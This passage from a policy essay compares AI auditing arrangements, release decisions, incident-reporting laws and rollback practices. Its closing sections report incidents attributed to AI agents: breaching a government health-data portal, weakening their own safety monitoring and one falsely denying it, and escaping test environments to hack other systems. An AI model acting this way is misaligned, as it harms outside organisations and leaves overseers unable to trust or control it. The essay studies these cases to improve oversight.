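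**Cooling-off periods** make it harder for a developer to reward a friendly auditor with a job. Charnock and colleagues suggest them, along with rotating staff between assignments so that they do not grow too close to one company. They warn that both measures have drawbacks when so few people have the skills, and that excluding everyone who has ever had ties to a developer would be impractical. In AI, rotation can also expose confidential information, since an evaluator who moves from assessing Anthropic to assessing OpenAI takes knowledge of Anthropic's methods to its main competitor. An auditing organisation could avoid this by keeping each evaluator at one developer and having colleagues who have never worked there review the evaluator's conclusions.

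Disclosing conflicts of interest is easier than forbidding them, but it leaves readers to judge whether a conflict affected the report. A reader who learns that an evaluator used to work at Anthropic cannot tell whether the report is more lenient as a result.

Accreditation can establish that an auditor is competent and has proper rules about conflicts of interest, but it does not change who pays the auditor or who can dismiss it. This was true of Arthur Andersen, which had all the licences it needed.

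**An overseer of auditors** would address the last question in the checklist. It could repeat a sample of each audit's tests, read the unredacted evidence and publish how often the auditor's conclusions went beyond that evidence. It would need legal powers to see confidential material, and its staff would need cooling-off periods to avoid a repeat of the KPMG affair. It could start small, since a few audits a year would give it enough work.

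Most of this requires legislation or an agreement among competitors, but a single company can reduce its auditor's need to please it. Anthropic could guarantee METR's access for two years and let only the Long-Term Benefit Trust end it early. OpenAI could give its board's safety committee the final decision on redactions and requests for more access, instead of leaving assessors to appeal to the committee after OpenAI's staff have refused. Neither step would give an auditor the power to stop a release, but the managers it criticised would no longer control its access.

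## Deciding on release and keeping the decision valid

An auditor can report that a model is dangerous but cannot keep it off the market. The finding protects people only if someone who can stop the release also has a reason to do so.

A developer has less reason than the public to delay a release for more testing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that another month of testing would cost the developer $100 million in lost sales. There is a 1% chance that the model has a flaw that would cause $50 billion of damage, and the extra tests have a 50% chance of finding it. The tests would prevent expected damage of $250 million (0.01 × 0.5 × $50 billion), so the public should want the delay. But if the developer could pay at most $5 billion before going bankrupt, the tests would save it an expected $25 million, and it does better by releasing at once. Some companies delay anyway, as Anthropic did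 in November 2026, but the public cannot count on that.

### Who can decide what

A developer can release a model, release it with limits, delay it or withdraw it. With limits, the developer might give access only to vetted customers or leave out a risky tool. A delay is more credible if the developer states what would end it, such as "until outside testers need at least a week to get past the filter", because otherwise it may end as soon as a competitor releases a model.

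| Who | What they can decide | What holds them back |
|---|---|---|
| Management | Any of the four, within hours | It is responsible for sales as well as safety |
| Board | Any of the four, by overruling management | It meets rarely and hears mostly from management |
| Customer | Whether to use the model, and with what permissions | It cannot control how other customers use the model |
| Insurer | Whether to cover a developer or customer, and on what conditions | It has few past losses from which to set a price |
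| Regulator | Whatever the law allows | It depends on the developer for information |

A company can make its own refusals more likely by separating the people who judge risk from the people who sell the product. The European Union's voluntary guide for developers, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), suggests that a board committee oversee risk and that the executive who monitors it have no responsibility for research or products. ("GPAI" stands for general-purpose AI.)

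A company that needs insurance to operate has to accept its insurer's conditions, even though insurers cannot order anyone to stop. An insurer could cover a prescribing service only while physicians keep reviewing a tenth of its prescriptions. That would work for injuries to individual patients, which are frequent enough to price, but no insurer would promise to pay for $50 billion of damage from an event that has never happened.

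### How the current laws compare

California passed the first state law on frontier AI in September 2025 (text in AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate) takes effect on 1 January 2027. In July 2026 Illinois became the third state with such a law and the first to require independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The Illinois law is the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, often called SB 315 (full text from the Illinois General Assembly).

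The EU's AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based, according to the European Commission. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the Commission could begin enforcing these rules on 2 August 2026, a year after they took effect.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
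|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Same | Same | Providers of general-purpose models; the strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk" |
| What they must publish | A framework, and a report on each new model | Same | Same, with the framework due from 2028, plus a redacted audit report | Under the Code, summaries of the framework and model reports where needed to manage risk; the full reports go to regulators |
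| Audit duty | None | None | Yearly compliance audit from 2028 | No yearly audit; the Code calls for outside evaluators, with exceptions |
| Incident deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Same as New York | Under the Code, 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
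| Power to stop a release | None | None on safety grounds | None on safety grounds | The Commission can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled, but does not approve models before release |

The three state laws enforce a company's own framework. A large developer can be fined for not doing what it promised in its framework, so a company with a vague framework runs little risk of a fine. None of these laws requires the state to test a model. Under the Illinois law, an auditor will also check whether the company complied.

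Only the EU's rules provide for testing the system itself. The AI Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them, and the Commission can run its own evaluations. Companies that sign the Code also promise to go ahead only if they judge the risk acceptable. They write their own criteria for acceptable risk, but these must normally include measurable capability levels and a safety margin. Signing is optional, and according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

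### What the laws leave out

New York and Illinois bar a large developer from operating a frontier model without a current disclosure statement. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts but contains nothing about safety, so the requirement is not equivalent to a licence. The fine for not filing is $1,000 a day, about what a developer with $500 million in annual revenue takes in every minute.

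The larger fines are small too. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue earns $1 million in 26 minutes, whereas a fine of 3% of its revenue would be $600 million. New York originally allowed fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but cut both by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. California had earlier given up more. The law firm ZwillGen notes that SB 53 omits several requirements of SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. These include yearly audits, a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and the ability to shut a model down completely. New York and Illinois have since adopted the 72-hour deadline, and Illinois has also adopted the audits, but no state has adopted the shutdown requirement.

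New York may still add to its rules, because a new office in the state's financial regulator can write regulations (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The Act mentions further reporting and publication requirements, which would give outsiders more information but would not let the office block a model.

The state laws may not even cover some of the most capable models. They apply only to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer, including some that advanced the frontier. If his figures include all the computation that counts under the laws, such as later fine-tuning, the developer has no legal duty to publish a report on those models or to report incidents involving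 them. California's Department of Technology has until 1 January 2027 to recommend whether to change the state's definition of a covered model.

The Illinois audit is the most demanding requirement in the three state laws. The auditor must get all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor's report states whether the company "substantially complied", describes any material deviations and assesses internal controls. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

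But the company chooses the auditor, and the audit can find full compliance with a weak framework. The Act also entitles state officials only to the redacted report, so they may never see evidence the company treats as a trade secret.

States are also starting to regulate the auditors. According to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, California has created a registry of AI auditors and barred unregistered ones from offering audits. Virginia has asked a legislative commission to recommend a licensing scheme.

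The European Commission's main power, set out in *Article 93*, is to request that a developer reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A developer that refuses can be fined. Before making a request, the Commission can hold talks with the developer and make any promises from those talks binding.

This power is most useful once a model is on sale. Signatories to the Code give the EU's AI Office a full report on each model, including the reasons for releasing it, by the day of release. If the office considers a company to be acting in good faith, the company can send an interim report first and the full one up to 15 business days later, when millions of people may already be using the model.

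### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump announced a voluntary agreement with the heads of several AI companies. He called it "morally binding" and predicted that the companies would police each other (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Meta's Mark Zuckerberg spoke of internal risk reviews and external auditors.

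The accord's four commitments had no dates until December, when the six signatories agreed deadlines with the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the signatories as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX.

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models, engage an outside auditor, and announce a dated plan for technical controls |
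| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls, and try to convene an independent board committee to check compliance |

The accord sets no penalty for missing a deadline and no date by which an auditor must finish. A company could meet the commitment to hire an auditor by signing a contract on 31 December, even if the auditor never published anything.

The auditors will also arrive a month before the standards. An auditor could use that month to criticise the drafts. But the company writes the standards, so it could set them at a level it knows it already meets. In the accord's favour, auditors will start a year before Illinois requires them, and all six companies have agreed to the same dates, which makes it easy to see who is late.

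### The federal bills

Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, described three major proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stricter state laws.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to certification, because a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, though most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar go further with a separate bill to ban superintelligent AI.

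### Whether a regulator should approve releases

Competition is a good reason to require approval. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause because a company that stops alone falls behind. A regulator that applied the same rule to every developer would remove that objection, at least among the companies it can reach.

Some releases also cannot be undone. If a developer lets people download a model's weights, no later order can retrieve every copy. A regulator that can act only after release has no effective remedy in that case, and a fine is inadequate if the damage exceeds what the company can pay.

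A common argument against approval is that regulators know too little to write good rules. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), calls this an evidence dilemma. Governments that act too early may entrench ineffective policies, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report defends California's approach, in which companies design their own risk management and disclose evidence about it, while the government checks their claims.

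Singer and colleagues want California to go beyond SB 53 by building up its capacity to evaluate models and making sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. One author has since moved to Anthropic, another to the California office that receives incident reports, and an adviser to OpenAI.

The "verify" half is so far the weaker. SB 53 gives the state confidential risk summaries and incident reports, protects whistleblowers, and lets the state fine a company for misleading statements. It does not give officials a right to enter a company and test a model, so they could suspect that a company's claim was false and have no way to check it themselves.

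Opponents can also argue that an official who approved a general assistant would be endorsing a guess, because nobody can yet show that such a system meets a limit of one catastrophe in ten million years. The public might then mistake the approval for a guarantee. Delay would also do harm if a model could help doctors or find security flaws before criminals do. And approval at release would not prevent a model from causing harm earlier, while only employees were using it.

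These objections are much weaker against a regulator that can refuse when evidence is missing than against one that has to declare each model safe, where they are strong. Even without an agreed failure rate, an official can reject an application if the developer tested only a version that refuses dangerous requests, or cannot say where its filter runs. The regulator could start with those grounds and add numerical limits as the evidence improves. To cover internal use, the law could require the same evidence before employees give a model access to important systems.

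### When an assessment stops being valid

A release decision relies on facts that can change the next day. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* therefore requires developers to state in advance the foreseeable conditions under which their reasons for going ahead would no longer hold. For the free AI assistant from the first section, the list might include these invented conditions:

- someone finds a way past the weapons filter that works on more than one dangerous question in ten;
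- the developer lets the assistant run code or place orders;
- the filter stops running for any group of users for more than an hour;
- another company reports a serious incident with a similar model.

The developer must update its report when one of these conditions is met, the model's abilities or uses change materially, a serious incident or near miss occurs, or new research casts doubt on its tests. If it deliberately changes the model, it must finish a full new assessment before the change goes on the market. For its most capable models, it must also send the AI Office an update at least every six months, unless the model has not changed, a more capable one is due in less than a month, or the model counts as similarly safe to one already assessed.

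The state laws require a new public report when a developer releases a "substantially modified" model, but the developer explains in its own framework how it decides what counts. A developer could make twenty small updates and consider none of them substantial, even if their combined effect is large. It can avoid this by comparing each update with the last version it fully assessed instead of the previous version.

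### Changes agreed in advance

A full assessment takes weeks, and some developers change their products every few days. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faced a similar problem with medical software that manufacturers wanted to keep improving. A 2022 law lets manufacturers agree on later changes with the FDA by submitting a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The plan lists the changes the manufacturer intends to make, the tests each must pass and the risks each could bring.

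Suppose the maker of the program that looks for diabetic eye disease expects to support a second camera. Its plan might allow this if the program still finds at least 85% of cases in 300 patients photographed with the new camera. The maker could then add the camera as soon as it had those results. It would have to apply again for the program to look for glaucoma as well, because that is a different purpose.

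An AI regulator could use the same approach for routine updates. It might let a developer retrain its weapons filter every week, as long as each version stops at least as many attacks as the approved one. An outside tester would keep the test attacks secret, so the developer could not tune the filter to pass.

The approach works less well for the model itself. A developer can specify in advance what a new filter should do, but often learns what a new model can do only after training it. A new model should therefore need a new assessment, even if the plan for the old one was good.

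### Staged access, monitoring and rollback

Developers can limit the damage from an unknown fault by admitting users gradually. Suppose a model does something seriously harmful once in a million conversations, and the developer starts with 10,000 users who each have ten conversations a day. In two weeks they have 1.4 million conversations, so there is a 75% chance that the fault appears at least once (1 − e⁻¹·⁴). With 100 million users, the fault would appear about 1,000 times on the first day.

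The developer still has to notice the fault when it occurs. If monitoring catches only half of such cases, the chance of finding the fault in the first stage falls to 50%. Early users may also differ from later ones. Vetted customers rarely try to build weapons, and an attacker who has found a weakness may wait for the full release before using it. A first stage with no detected incidents is therefore good evidence about accidents but only weak evidence about misuse.

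Independent evaluators can look for risks that the company misses. Under the Code, signatories give a suitable number of these evaluators free access to their most capable released models, including the versions with the fewest safeguards. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally can't delay publication of a finding by more than 30 business days.

When monitoring finds a serious fault, the fastest remedy is often to roll back to an earlier version. A fault that appears 1,000 times a day will appear about 4,000 more times if the developer investigates for four days before acting, but only about 42 more times if the developer rolls back within an hour and investigates afterwards.

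A rollback that quick takes preparation. The developer has to keep the old version running, check that its filters still work with that version, and give someone on duty the authority to switch without asking. It should also practise the switch. A hospital that has rebuilt its filing system around a feature found only in the new version needs a plan for working without that feature. A rollback cannot recall downloaded weights or undo what an agent has already done.

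### Aviation's repair orders

When the FAA finds an unsafe condition in one aircraft that is likely to exist in others of the same design, it can issue an airworthiness directive, a legally binding order to inspect, repair or change every affected aircraft. An airline may not fly an aircraft that does not comply, even if that aircraft has had no problems.

AI has no real equivalent. If a coding agent destroys one customer's database, the developer can fix the model for everyone, but no American authority can order every business using the agent to reduce the agent's permissions until the fix is ready. That power would matter most when the fault lies partly in how customers set up the agent, because the developer cannot change their setups itself.

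The Boeing 737 MAX shows that the effectiveness of such a power depends on what the regulator orders. On 7 November 2018, nine days after the first crash, the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions to the flight manual within three days. The order left the faulty software in place and relied on pilots to respond correctly. An internal FAA analysis the next month estimated that, without a fix, the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The aircraft kept flying, and the second crash followed in March 2019. The FAA grounded the fleet three days later and did not let it return until November 2020, when a new directive required changes to the software.

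The first order would have been much safer if the FAA had grounded the aircraft and then worked out the repair. For AI, a warning to users would correspond to the manual change, and a rollback to grounding. A regulator should hesitate to accept a warning if a single user mistake could be fatal.

### What happened after the OpenAI incidents of 2026

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the Australian government did not learn of it until September, at least nine weeks later. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

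Nine weeks is far longer than any deadline in the table, but OpenAI may not have broken one. The deadlines run from when the company discovers an incident, which may be long after it happens. More importantly, the state laws define a critical safety incident so narrowly that the breach would probably not have counted. They cover deaths and injuries from stolen weights or loss of control, and catastrophic harm, meaning more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in damage. The only other category is a model that deceives its developer to get round controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

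The Code is broader. It gives signatories two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for serious harm to health or property. But those reports go to European authorities. Neither the Code nor the state laws require a developer to tell the organisation whose system its agent entered, although data breach laws may. In the Medicare case, that organisation had the most urgent need to know, since it could have checked its records and closed the gap.

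Another OpenAI case involved an attack on Hugging Face, the site that hosts AI models. The Transparency Coalition says news of the attack, which The New York Times covered on 3 September, made the world aware that powerful models need safeguards. According to Apollo Research, the incident arose well before the model was finished. State laws require public reports when a model is released, which would have been too late. Companies must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, but these are confidential.

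OpenAI has since published more. Fortune reported that the company had disclosed 19 cases of misbehaving agents by 16 October, most from May or June. Four days later, according to ABC News, OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied having done so. These later disclosures seem to have come faster, and they deserve credit because companies that publish embarrassing cases help others prevent similar ones.

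The monitoring cases also show how much the legal definition leaves to the company's judgement. An agent that disables monitoring and denies it nearly fits the category for deception. But OpenAI thought the cause might be "benign" over-persistence, and a company that believes this can conclude that the risk of catastrophe has not materially increased. The state would then receive no report and could not dispute that conclusion. A better rule would require a report whenever a model disables its monitoring, and let the recipients judge the risk.

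Aviation deals with near misses separately. American pilots can report their own mistakes confidentially to a system that NASA runs, and the FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the pilot reports them within ten days. Employees of AI companies could use a similar system, because an agent that nearly caused harm reveals the same weakness as one that did, but no injured party will demand an explanation from the company.

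Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as early as that month, after both disclosed that agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. The investigations may test the reach of the EU's AI Act. The Next Web reports that some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers such testing. If they are right, the Commission might have no power over a model while only its developer is running it, though it could recall the same model a month later, once customers were using it.
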